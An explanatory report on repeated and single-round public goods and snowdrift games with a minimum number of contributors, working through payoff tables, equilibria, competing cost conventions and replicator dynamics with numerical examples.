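# Minimum numbers of contributors in repeated public goods and snowdrift games

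## The two games and the payoffs under a threshold

Public goods games and snowdrift games are standard game theory models of groups whose members can contribute to something that benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute. In the simplest versions, one contributor is enough to produce some benefit, but many real tasks need more. Suppose a snowdrift blocks five drivers and takes at least four people to clear. Each driver wants to get home but would rather sit in a warm car while the others dig. If four dig, the road opens for all five, but if only three dig, it stays closed and their effort is wasted.

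The threshold, m, is the smallest number of contributors at which the group gets its benefit. In this example, m is 4 and the group size, n, is 5. A contributor is a player who helps produce the benefit in a given round, and a free rider is one who does not (most papers use "cooperator" and "defector"). With a threshold, no driver has a reason to be the first to dig, because one digger alone achieves nothing, but once three are digging, the fourth has a strong reason to join them. The payoffs determine which incentive is stronger at each m, and whether it matters that the same people will face the same drift again next week.

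Some collective tasks need a minimum number of contributors. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, give the example of clearing snow: one person can shift only so much, and a new drift may form before a small crew has cleared the old one. They also mention building an Amish church and sandbagging a river before a flood. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, describe lionesses in Namibia's Etosha National Park, where two on the wings drive prey towards one or two others waiting in the centre. This way of hunting needs at least three lionesses and works better with four.

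### What contributors and free riders get

The snowdrift game models tasks like building the church, where an extra builder reduces everyone's share of the work but does not make the church more useful. The public goods game models tasks like the hunt, where an extra lioness makes it more productive.

In the public goods game, each contributor puts an amount c into a common pot. If at least m of the n players contribute, the pot grows by a factor of r and all n players share it equally, including those who paid nothing. If fewer than m contribute, nobody gets anything and the contributors lose their money. The multiplier r lies between 1 and n, so the group gains from each coin in a successful pot, but the player who put it in gets back only r/n of it.

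In the snowdrift game, the whole job has a cost c. If at least m players contribute, every player gets a fixed benefit b and the contributors split c equally. If fewer than m contribute, nobody gets b.

Let z be the number of *other* players who contribute. *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao, 2021) defines the payoffs of the two games as follows.

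| | Threshold met | Threshold missed |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, contributor | rc(z + 1)/n − c | −c |
| Public goods, free rider | rcz/n | 0 |
| Snowdrift, contributor | b − c/(z + 1) | −c/(z + 1) |
| Snowdrift, free rider | b | 0 |

A contributor counts towards the threshold, so the threshold is met for a contributor when z + 1 ≥ m and for a free rider when z ≥ m.

This report uses two numerical examples throughout. The first is a public goods game with n = 5, r = 2 and c = 1, so each coin in a successful pot returns 2/5 = 0.4 to every player. With four contributors, the pot of 4 becomes 8, and each of the five players receives 1.6. The free rider keeps the full 1.6, and each contributor nets 1.6 − 1 = 0.6.

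| Public goods game, number of others contributing (z) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, contributor | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| m = 1, free rider | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| m = 4, contributor | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| m = 4, free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The snowdrift game has n = 5 players, a benefit b = 2 to each player if the road is cleared, and a total cost c = 1 that the diggers split equally. If four players dig, each bears a cost of 1/4 and nets 1.75, while the fifth, who stays in the car, gets the full 2.

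| Snowdrift game, number of others contributing (z) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, contributor | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.8 |
| m = 1, free rider | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| m = 4, contributor | −1 | −0.5 | −0.33 | 1.75 | 1.8 |
| m = 4, free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A threshold of 1 is no threshold at all, and the m = 1 rows are simply the ordinary versions of the two games.

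Raising m from 1 to 4 never increases a payoff in either table. It only removes benefits that a smaller group of contributors would have produced. A threshold can still help because free riders lose those benefits too. In the public goods game at m = 1, contributing leaves a player 0.6 worse off than free riding, whatever the others do. At m = 4 the disadvantage grows to 1 when two or fewer others contribute. But when exactly three others contribute, the player is pivotal, meaning that their own coin decides whether the pot pays out. Contributing is then better by 0.6, because the free rider's payoff in that column has dropped from 1.2 to 0 while the contributor's has not changed.

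### In what sense these are social dilemmas

Game theorists call a game a social dilemma when private and common interest conflict, though they do not all draw the line in the same place. Frieswijk and her co-authors use three conditions:

1. Every player, contributor or free rider, does at least as well when one more of the others contributes.
2. In any group that contains both kinds, the free riders earn strictly more than the contributors.
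3. Everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does.

Both examples meet the conditions at m = 1 and at m = 4. Payoffs never fall from left to right along any row. Full contribution gives each player 1 in the public goods game and 1.8 in the snowdrift game, against 0 when nobody contributes. Free riders also earn more than contributors in the same group. This comparison runs diagonally in the tables because, in a group with four contributors, each contributor has three contributing co-players and the free rider has four. The contributor gets 0.6 and the free rider 1.6 in the public goods game, and they get 1.75 and 2 in the snowdrift game.

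Contributing can be the better choice even though a free rider earns more than the contributors in the same group. If m = 4 and three others contribute, a player who switches from contributing to free riding reduces the number of contributors from four to three, and the benefit vanishes. The payoffs to compare for this decision are in the same column, where the number of other contributors is fixed. With three others contributing, a contributor earns 0.6 in the public goods game and 1.75 in the snowdrift game, while a free rider earns 0 in both.

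Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, distinguish the two comparisons. They reserve "social dilemma" for games in which free riders do better within every mixed group *and* switching to free riding always raises a player's payoff. If either condition holds only in some cases, they call the game a "relaxed" social dilemma. By that standard, the public goods example is a full social dilemma at m = 1 and a relaxed one at m = 4. The snowdrift example is relaxed even at m = 1, since a driver does better to dig alone (1) than to sit in the snow (0). They state that the threshold snowdrift game is a full social dilemma when the cost exceeds the benefit divided by m, but by their own payoffs the cost must exceed the benefit *multiplied* by m, because the last digger needed bears a cost of only c/m and gains b. With b = 2 and m = 4, the cost would have to be above 8,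 and in the example it is 1.

### What a failed contribution costs

Researchers agree on how much each player contributes when the threshold is met, but not on how much contributors lose when it is missed. This choice is easy to overlook because it affects only one case of the payoff function. The question does not arise at m = 1, because a single contributor is enough to meet the threshold.

Models of the public goods game, including those of Pacheco and colleagues and Frieswijk and colleagues, usually assume that contributors lose their whole contribution if the group falls short of the threshold. Models of the snowdrift game follow one of two conventions. Frieswijk and colleagues divide the cost of clearing the road, c, by the actual number of diggers, so a lone digger loses all of c. In the model of Souza and colleagues, each failed digger loses c/m, the most that any digger bears in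 a successful job. The second convention suits the story better. If four diggers are needed and three turn up, each doing a quarter of the work, they spend three quarters of the effort and presumably clear three quarters of the drift. Under the first convention, the three together bear the full cost of clearing the road, even though it is still blocked. The rules may also refund failed contributions, which makes sense for pledges of money but hardly for shovelling.

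In the snowdrift example at m = 4, suppose a player expects each of the other four to decide by a fair coin toss whether to dig. Exactly three others dig with probability 4/16, and digging then gains the player 1.75. All four dig with probability 1/16, and digging then leaves the player 0.2 worse off than staying in the car. These two cases contribute 4/16 × 1.75 − 1/16 × 0.2 = 0.425 to the expected advantage of digging. The expected loss in the other 11 of 16 cases, in which two or fewer others dig, still has to be subtracted.

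| A failed contributor pays | Loss when 0, 1 or 2 others contribute | Expected loss | Net advantage of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the full c | 1, 1, 1 | 0.688 | −0.263 |
| c divided by the number of contributors | 1, 0.5, 0.33 | 0.313 | 0.113 |
| c/m | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.172 | 0.253 |
| nothing (refund) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.425 |

Given the same road, benefit and beliefs about the others, a player should dig under three of the conventions and stay in the car under the one that charges the full c. Two papers on "the threshold snowdrift game" can therefore reach different numbers without either being wrong. A refund also changes the type of game, because below the threshold a contributor and a free rider both end up with 0. Free riders then no longer earn strictly more in every mixed group, so the conditions listed above fail.

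### A variant with a fixed benefit and no sharing of costs

A large part of the literature uses a third payoff function, simpler than the other two. Each contributor pays the full cost c, and if at least m players contribute, every player receives the same benefit b, regardless of how many contributors there are beyond m. This function goes back to *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984), which covers it with and without refunds. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) and *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) both use it without refunds, with b = 1 and c between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the game is the volunteer's dilemma, in which only one person needs to pay the cost for everyone to benefit.

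With b = 2 and c = 1 (or, on the normalised scale, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5) and m = 4, a contributor gets −1 when two or fewer others contribute and 1 otherwise. A free rider gets 2 when four others contribute and 0 otherwise. Contributing changes a player's benefit only when the player is pivotal, which here means that exactly three others contribute. In every other case, the contributor simply loses c. Theorists like this structure because it keeps the algebra short.

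The three games differ most in what they imply for a group that has already reached its threshold. Adding up the payoffs of all five players gives these totals:

| Total payoff of the group, m = 4 | Four contributors | Five contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 5 |
| Snowdrift game | 9 | 9 |
| Fixed benefit, cost not shared | 6 | 5 |

In the public goods game, the group is best off when everybody contributes. In the snowdrift game, once m people are digging, another digger doesn't change the group's total payoff, but only divides the same work among more people. With a fixed benefit and unshared costs, any contribution beyond m is wasted, so the ideal is exactly m contributors. Someone then has to be let off, which is awkward in a single round but much less so if the group meets again and can take turns. Results from one of these games therefore need checking before they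 are applied to another, even when n, m, b and c are the same.

### Equilibrium, repetition and memory

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player would do better by changing only their own. A choice may be a probability, such as contributing one time in three. In the public goods example at m = 1, universal free riding is a Nash equilibrium because everyone gets 0 and a player who contributed alone would get −0.6. This is true even though all five would be better off if they all contributed. In the snowdrift example at m = 1, universal free riding is not an equilibrium because any one driver would gain by digging.

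In a repeated game, the same players meet over many rounds with the same payoffs and can see what happened in earlier rounds. A player's choice in one round can therefore affect what the others do later. Five neighbours who share a lane every winter are in a repeated game, unlike five strangers who meet once at a crossroads.

The discount factor, δ, measures how much the future counts. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, treat it as the probability that another round follows the present one. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 for δ = 0.5 and 10 for δ = 0.9. One can equally read δ as the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one, and the mathematics is the same. If a player earns π₀ in the opening round, π₁ in the next and so on, the average discounted payoff is

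(1 − δ)(π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the average on the scale of a single round, so a player who earns 1 in every round has an average of 1. A player who earns 1.6 in the first round and nothing afterwards has an average of 0.16 when δ is 0.9.

A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of a probability of contributing after each possible outcome of that round, where an outcome is the player's own choice together with the number of others who contributed. In a group of five, the player has two choices and the number of other contributors can be anything from zero to four, so there are ten such probabilities, plus one for the opening round. "Contribute if all five did so last time, otherwise do not" is a memory-one strategy, with a probability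 of 1 after one outcome and 0 after the other nine. "Give up after the third failure" is not memory-one because the player has to count failures over several rounds.

### Other meanings of "threshold"

The papers use different letters for the threshold. Souza's and Pacheco's groups write M, and Broom and colleagues write L. Nöldeke and Peña write k, as does De Jaegher, but Souza and Pacheco use k for the number of contributors. The names of the games also vary. Pacheco and colleagues use "N-person stag hunt" for what this report calls a public goods game with a threshold.

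The word "threshold" is even more likely to mislead, because authors also use it for critical values unrelated to a minimum number of contributors. In *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, the threshold for cooperation in a public goods game is a ratio of benefit to cost. For the ordinary linear game in an unstructured group, this ratio equals the number of players, which in the notation above is the point r = n, beyond which contributors get back more than they put in. Govaert and Cao's "threshold discount factors" are the values of δ above which one player can impose a given relation between the players' payoffs. Souza and colleagues use "coordination threshold" for the share of contributors in a whole population below which contributing dies out.

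"Threshold" can also describe behaviour, and this meaning is the most likely to mislead. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, discuss players who contribute only if at least M members of the group did so in the previous round. Here M determines how many free riders a player tolerates. In their game every contribution produces a benefit, starting with the first, yet a player with M = 4 would refuse to contribute after a round with three contributors.

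## Incentives in a single round

In a single round, a player decides once and never meets the group again. If fewer than m − 1 of the others contribute, the group fails whatever this player does. If exactly m − 1 contribute, the player is pivotal, meaning their choice decides whether the group succeeds. If m or more contribute, the group succeeds anyway. The gain from contributing is the contributor's payoff minus the free rider's payoff, with the number of other contributors, z, held fixed.

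| Others contributing (z) | Gain in the public goods game | Gain in the snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than m − 1 | −c | −c/(z + 1) |
| exactly m − 1 | rcm/n − c | b − c/m |
| m or more | rc/n − c | −c/(z + 1) |

Since r is smaller than n, only a pivotal player can gain by contributing. If some players contribute but fewer than m, each contributor gets nothing in return and would do better not to contribute. If more than m contribute, any one of them would also do better not to, because the others are enough to meet the threshold. The only possible pure-strategy equilibria are therefore that nobody contributes or that exactly m players do. The first is an equilibrium when a lone contributor would lose by contributing. The second is an equilibrium when a pivotal player gains by contributing, since the free riders have no reason to add more.

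### The public goods game: m must exceed n/r

A pivotal player gains rcm/n − c by contributing, which is positive only if m is greater than n/r. A player's own coin always returns less than one coin to that player, but a pivotal player who withholds it also loses the return on the other m − 1 coins. If each coin returns 0.4 to each player, m must be at least 3 for the pivotal player to gain by contributing.

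| m | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 3 | z = 4 | Contributors in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 or 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 or 4 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 or 5 |

With a threshold of m = 2, free riding remains the best choice whatever the others do, as in the game without a threshold, because the pivotal player contributes 1 and gets back only 0.8. At m = 3 the pivotal player gains 0.2, and any of the ten possible trios among the five players can form an equilibrium. At m = 4 the gain rises to 0.6, and any of the five possible groups of four can form an equilibrium. The pivotal player's incentive to contribute therefore grows with the threshold, but the player has to count on more of the others.

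In games without a threshold, n/r also determines the size of the smallest group whose members gain by contributing together even if nobody else does, which Schelling looked for in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). In the ordinary public goods example that group has three members, because three contributors earn 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 each and two would lose 0.2 each. Schelling's number is easy to confuse with the threshold, particularly as he called it k, the letter that some later authors use for m. The threshold is set by the technology or the rules, whereas Schelling's number depends on the contributors' payoffs. In a group of 100 with r = 2 and m = 10, ten contributors are enough to meet the threshold, but each gets back only 0.2 of the coin they put in. Contributors come out ahead only if there are at least 51 of them.

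A group of Schelling's size is not necessarily stable, either. In the five-player game without a threshold, each member of a contributing trio earns 0.2 but could earn 0.8 by not contributing while the other two still do. With a threshold of m = 3, a member who stopped contributing would earn nothing. A threshold therefore creates an equilibrium with contributors when it is at least as large as the smallest group whose members would gain by contributing together without a threshold.

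### The snowdrift game: the step from one digger to two

In the snowdrift example the pivotal player gains at every threshold, because even a lone digger would pay 1 for a benefit of 2.

| m | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 3 | z = 4 | Contributors in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.2 | 0 or 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.67 | −0.25 | −0.2 | 0 or 3 |
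| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.33 | 1.75 | −0.2 | 0 or 4 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −0.25 | 1.8 | 0 or 5 |

The most important change in the z = 0 column is between m = 1 and m = 2. When one digger is enough, a driver who expects nobody else to dig does better by digging. When two are needed, the same driver would lose 1 by digging, so nobody digging becomes an equilibrium. Raising m above 2 slightly increases the pivotal player's gain but adds no new kind of equilibrium.

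A threshold thus has opposite effects in the two games. In the public goods game, the group fails at every equilibrium without a threshold, and a high enough threshold adds equilibria in which it succeeds. In the snowdrift game without a threshold, somebody clears the road at every equilibrium in which players don't randomize, and any threshold above 1 adds an equilibrium in which the road stays blocked.

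The difference comes from the assumption that b exceeds c. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, describes fishermen who would split the cost of a lighthouse among those willing to pay. If the lighthouse costs more than it is worth to any one of them, no fisherman will build it alone, and nobody needs to join once somebody else is building it. Free riding is therefore always best, even though the cost would be shared. Requiring at least m contributors makes contributing worthwhile for a pivotal player if the gain b − c/m is positive. This holds when m > c/b, the snowdrift counterpart of m > n/r. Suppose the lighthouse costs 5 and is worth 2 to each fisherman. If the builder will start only when at least three have signed up, each of three signatories pays 1.67 for a benefit of 2, and none can withdraw without losing the lighthouse.

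### When one is enough, and when everyone is needed

At m = 1, with a fixed benefit worth more than the cost, the game is a volunteer's dilemma. Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, give the example of an empty toner cartridge in a shared printer, where one person has to get dirty hands and everybody would prefer that somebody else did it. The snowdrift game at m = 1 has the same structure, except that extra volunteers reduce each volunteer's work. The public goods example at m = 1 is not a volunteer's dilemma, because even a player who expects nobody else to contribute does better to keep the coin.

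In a volunteer's dilemma, one contribution is enough, but each player would prefer that someone else make it. If the five drivers cannot tell each other apart and all follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is for each to dig with a probability of about 0.26. The chance that none of the other four digs is then 0.74⁴, or about 0.30, so digging raises a driver's expected benefit by 0.30 × 2 = 0.60, which equals the driver's expected share of the cost. The probability that nobody digs and all five stay stuck is 0.74⁵, or about 22 per cent, even though any one of them would have gained by clearing the road alone.

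When m = n, the group needs everyone to contribute, so there is no temptation to free ride. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, or an assurance game. Hovi's example is a quiet Sunday in the suburbs, where a single lawnmower ruins the silence for everyone, including the neighbour who is mowing. In the public goods example at m = 5, full contribution gives each player 1, and anyone who withdraws gets 0. Everyone wants the same outcome, and the only reason to hold back is doubt about the others. But if one player holds back out of doubt, the others do better to hold back too.

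### The problems in between

If m lies between these extremes, a group faces both difficulties at once. *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2014) describes an e-mail from a boss who needs exactly two staff members as union representatives. Everyone wants the posts filled, but replying makes a difference only if exactly one other person volunteers. If nobody else does, one volunteer is too few, and if two others do, a third is not needed.

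Cooperation is difficult partly because players must trust each other to contribute. Suppose a player in the public goods game with m = 4 believes that either exactly three others will contribute or nobody will. Contributing gains 0.6 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so the player should contribute only if the chance of the first is above 1/1.6, or 62.5 per cent. At m = 3 the gain is only 0.2, and the required chance is 83 per cent. In the snowdrift example with m = 4 the gain is 1.75, so 36 per cent is enough. Players may therefore need very different amounts of confidence in two games with the same equilibria.

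The rest of the difficulty is deciding who contributes. Even if all five drivers are sure that four of them will dig, each would prefer to be the one who doesn't. Being that driver is worth one coin in the public goods game but only 0.25 in the snowdrift game, which a driver might not think worth arguing about.

This conflict exists partly because players can only contribute everything or nothing. *Cooperation and Coordination in Threshold Public Goods Games with Asymmetric Players* (2023) analyses a game in which players choose how much to give. Exactly meeting the threshold is also an equilibrium in that game, and players may disagree about how to divide the burden, but equal players can settle on the obvious equal shares. If the five players in the public goods example could split their coins, each could contribute 0.8, for a pot of 4 and a net gain of 0.8 each. The analysis also finds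 that the no-contribution equilibrium disappears if one player is able and willing to reach the threshold alone, which confirms the importance of the step from m = 1 to m = 2.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

For decades, people have objected to treating every public good as a prisoner's dilemma, in which free riding is best whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all contributed. Taylor and Ward (1982) drew attention to "lumpy" goods, which a group either gets or doesn't, and suggested that lakes and fisheries are partly of this kind because they withstand exploitation up to a critical level and then collapse. Their example of a committee vote, which Hovi works through, is a threshold game. If three opponents of a proposal are certain to attend and a tie defeats it, at least four of its five supporters must attend for it to pass. A supporter who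 expects exactly three other supporters to attend should go, and otherwise should stay at home.

Hampton (1987), in *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, also argued against equating free-rider problems with the prisoner's dilemma. According to Sollars (2003), Hampton held that producing a good in a single step is a battle of the sexes, a game in which everyone prefers any agreement to none but people disagree about which is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* applies this game to Hobbes's citizens, who all prefer some sovereign to civil war but would not all choose the same one. Hampton inferred that the players could reach a good outcome more easily than in a prisoner's dilemma or in Chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Sollars objected that Hampton had stated no condition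 that would distinguish the examples from Chicken.

The payoffs show what such a condition would have to be. Suppose that m = 4, three players are certain to contribute, and the remaining two are making up their minds. The payoffs to either of those two are:

| | Both contribute | Only this player does | Only the other does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
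| Snowdrift game | 1.8 | 1.75 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed benefit, cost not shared | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the public goods and snowdrift games, a player who contributes is better off if the other contributes too, just as a driver who swerves in Chicken is better off if the other also swerves. In a battle of the sexes, a contributor must be worse off when both contribute than under the agreed division, so neither player wants anyone to depart from it. The game with a fixed benefit lies on the border between the two, because a superfluous contribution neither helps nor harms those who have already contributed. Sollars's objection is therefore sound, and the two games with shared returns or shared costs are forms of Chicken.

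Hampton, Hovi, and Taylor and Ward were right that these payoffs do not form a prisoner's dilemma, but lumpiness alone does not guarantee this. The public goods example is as lumpy at m = 2 as at m = 4, yet free riding is always best at m = 2.

### Equilibria that need roles

Palfrey and Rosenthal found the same pure-strategy equilibria in the game with a fixed benefit and unshared costs, when contributions are not refunded if too few people contribute. Either nobody contributes or exactly m players do.

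An objection to equilibria with exactly m contributors is that players have no way to know who should contribute. A plan in which drivers 1 to 4 dig and driver 5 stays in the car works only if the drivers know their numbers. Without such labels, theorists look for symmetric equilibria, in which all players contribute with the same probability p. Nöldeke and Peña consider only these for that reason, but note that this is not appropriate for people who meet repeatedly and can refer to what each did before. For four players and a threshold of two, Spiller and Bolle count 7 equilibria in which every player makes a definite choice, 2 in which everybody randomises and 24 in which only some players randomise. Almost all of these depend on a tacit agreement about who does what.

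In a symmetric equilibrium with 0 < p < 1, contributing and free riding must have the same expected payoff. In the game with a fixed benefit, this requires the probability of being pivotal to equal the cost of contributing divided by the benefit. With n = 5 and m = 4, a player is pivotal when exactly three of the four others contribute, which has probability 4p³(1 − p). This probability is largest at p = 0.75, where it is 0.42. In the running example the cost is half the benefit, so no value of p satisfies the condition, and the only symmetric equilibrium is that nobody contributes.

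The public goods example has the same problem. At m = 4, a coin returns 1.6 to a pivotal player and 0.4 to one who contributes when all four others do. The expected return is 1.6 × 4p³(1 − p) + 0.4 × p⁴, which peaks at 0.82 when p = 0.8, less than the one coin contributed. At m = 3, the peak is 0.60. The threshold does create other equilibria in this game, but five strangers who cannot tell each other apart cannot reach them in a single round, so they all free ride.

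Cooperation is much easier to sustain in the snowdrift example. At m = 4 it has symmetric equilibria at p = 0, at about p = 0.46 and at about p = 0.97. At the highest, the drivers clear the road more than 99% of the time and earn an average of 1.79 each, compared with 1.8 if all five always dug. The middle value matters mainly as a tipping point in a population where contributing can spread or die out. Being able to tell each other apart makes little difference to these drivers, but it is decisive in the public goods example at m = 3 or m = 4.

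Players can assign roles by talking beforehand, but taking part in the talks is also voluntary, as Dixit and Olson (1997) point out in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* In their model, people first choose whether to participate, and only those who do then bargain with each other. The model has efficient equilibria, but even very small transaction costs upset them.

Personal ties may do better. Dufwenberg and Patel add reciprocity, the wish to be kind to those who are kind to you, to a game that splits the cost among all contributors when there are more than needed and refunds them when there are too few. If two contributors are needed and two of the three players are close friends, the only stable outcome is that the friends contribute, because neither will leave the other to share the cost with the outsider. With a second outsider, this is no longer the only stable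 outcome, since the two outsiders can contribute instead and the friends then have no reason to step in. Neither reciprocity nor cost sharing works alone. Groups that meet again can more simply take turns.

### Too little contribution, but never too much

In a public goods game with a threshold, full contribution is an equilibrium only when the threshold m equals the group size n. With m = 4 and n = 5, any one of five contributors earns 1 but would earn 1.6 by dropping out. Pacheco and colleagues' label for the game, "N-person stag hunt", might wrongly suggest that once everybody contributes, everybody will continue even when m < n.

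*Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) defines the distinction by the signs of the gains from contributing. A game has greed if a player gains by free riding on contributors, and fear if a player loses by contributing among free riders. A prisoner's dilemma has both, a snowdrift game has only greed, and a stag hunt has only fear. When m lies between 1 and n and the pivotal player gains by contributing, a threshold game has fear below the threshold and greed above it. It belongs to none of the three classes, since it has both fear and greed but contributing is still the better choice for a pivotal player. The public goods example is such a game at m = 3 and m = 4, but at m = 2 free riding is always best and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The "snowdrift game with a threshold" is not a snowdrift game in this sense when m is 2 or more.

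Peña and Nöldeke also compare symmetric equilibria with the probability of contributing that would give everyone the highest average payoff. Their slightly stricter notion of equilibrium requires that no rare alternative does better once everyone has adopted the strategy. In prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games with any number of players, every inefficient equilibrium has too little contribution. In a stag hunt there can be too much, but only if an extra contributor makes some of the other players worse off, as when a work crew is so large that its members get in each other's way.

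The result also holds for the threshold games outside their classes. In both running examples, a player never loses when another player contributes. If everybody lowers their probability of contributing from its level at a symmetric equilibrium, each player meets fewer contributors on average, which cannot raise the payoff from either choice. Each player was already getting the payoff of the better choice at the equilibrium, so nobody gains from the reduction. Contribution at the equilibrium therefore cannot have been too high.

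With assigned roles, whether the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs. In the snowdrift game and in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game, no number of contributors gives the group a larger total than exactly m. In the public goods game at m = 4, a fifth contributor would raise the total, but the fifth player earns more by keeping the coin. Palfrey and Rosenthal's finding that the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium therefore does not carry over to a public goods game in which every further coin still earns a return, unless m = n.

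## Whether contributing can spread in a population

The analysis of a single round shows which combinations of choices are stable, but not how players would arrive at one of them. Evolutionary game theory studies this by modelling a large population whose members copy more successful behaviour. For example, the population might be thousands of drivers in a snowy region. Every morning, five random strangers meet at a blocked crossroads, play one round and never meet again. From time to time, a driver compares payoffs with another driver and switches to the other's behaviour if it has done better, without having to work out what anyone else will do. *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos, 2014) models climate agreements in the same way, with players who copy more successful peers instead of calculating their best choice.

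### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of contributors in the population, and let f_C and f_D be the average payoffs of contributors and free riders. The replicator equation describes how the share changes:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

Copying changes the share of contributors only when the two drivers who compare earnings behave differently, and the factor x(1 − x) reflects the chance of this. The factor is never negative, so the direction of change depends only on which behaviour earns more. The share stops changing at 0, at 1, and wherever contributors and free riders earn the same. Such a resting point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. An unstable resting point between 0 and 1 is a tipping point. Contributing dies out if its share starts below that point and grows if it starts above.

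Because the groups form at random, the number of contributors among a player's co-players, z, follows a binomial distribution. The payoff difference is the average of the gains from contributing in a single round, weighted by the probability of each z:

f_C − f_D = Σ C(n − 1, z) xᶻ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᶻ × (gain at z), summed over z from 0 to n − 1.

Here C(n − 1, z) is the number of ways to choose z of the n − 1 co-players. In the public goods example at m = 4, the gains for z = 0 to 4 are −1, −1, −1, 0.6 and −0.6. If 80 per cent of the population contributes, the probability that exactly three of the four co-players contribute is 0.41, and the probability that all four do is the same, so the gain of 0.6 and the loss of 0.6 cancel out on average. In the remaining 18 per cent of groups the contributor loses 1. Contributors therefore earn 0.18 less than free riders on average, and their share falls.

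*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) uses a property of polynomials of this kind to draw conclusions from the signs of the gains before any such calculation. As x rises from 0 to 1, the payoff difference changes sign no more often than the list of gains does, and it starts and ends with the same signs as the list. In the snowdrift game at m = 1, the gains go from positive to negative, so the difference crosses zero once, at a stable mixture of contributors and free riders. When the group needs everybody to contribute, the gains go from negative to positive, and the single crossing is a tipping point above which the population moves to full contribution.

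For thresholds in between, the gains are negative, then positive for the pivotal player, then negative again, so the payoff difference starts and ends below zero. Either it crosses zero twice, first at a tipping point and then at a stable mixture, or contributing always dies out. In the borderline case, the curve only touches zero. Which of these happens depends on the size of the gains as well as their signs.

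### A critical multiplier in the public goods game

Pacheco and colleagues worked this out for the public goods game with a threshold. In the notation used here, their payoff difference is

f_C − f_D = c[(r/n)R(x) − 1],

where R(x) is m times the probability that exactly m − 1 co-players contribute, plus the probability that m or more do. A coin returns (r/n)R(x) on average, and contributing pays when this exceeds 1. They proved that R rises from 0 at x = 0 to a single peak at x = m/n, and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Contributing is therefore most attractive when the average group has exactly as many contributors as it needs. If a coin does not pay for itself at that share, it does not do so at any other.

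| Multiplier relative to group size | Resting points between 0 and 1 | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|
| r/n below 1/R(m/n) | none | nobody contributes |
| r/n equal to 1/R(m/n) | one, unstable, at m/n | nobody contributes, after any downward disturbance |
| r/n above 1/R(m/n), up to 1 | two | nobody contributes, or a stable mixture |
| r/n above 1 | one, unstable | nobody contributes, or everybody does |

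The article misprints the critical ratio as R(m/n), while the supplement by Pacheco and colleagues gives the correct inverse. The article also states that contributors have no chance whenever r is smaller than m, but its own formula contradicts this. With n = 20 and m = 10, the critical multiplier is about 8.8, which is less than m.

For n = 5 and m = 4, R(x) = 16x³ − 15x⁴, which peaks at 2.048 when x = 0.8. The critical multiplier is 5/2.048, or about 2.44. The running example has r = 2, which is below this, so contributing dies out from any starting share below 1. At r = 3, contributors and free riders earn the same when 16x³ − 15x⁴ = 5/3, which has solutions at about 0.64 and 0.93. The following table shows the results of the same calculation at other thresholds. The first percentage in each cell is the tipping point and the second is the stable share.

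| m | Smallest r at which contributing can persist | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 4.11 | none | none | none |
| 3 | 3.31 | none | none | 41%, 82% |
| 4 | 2.44 | none | 64%, 93% | 54%, 98% |
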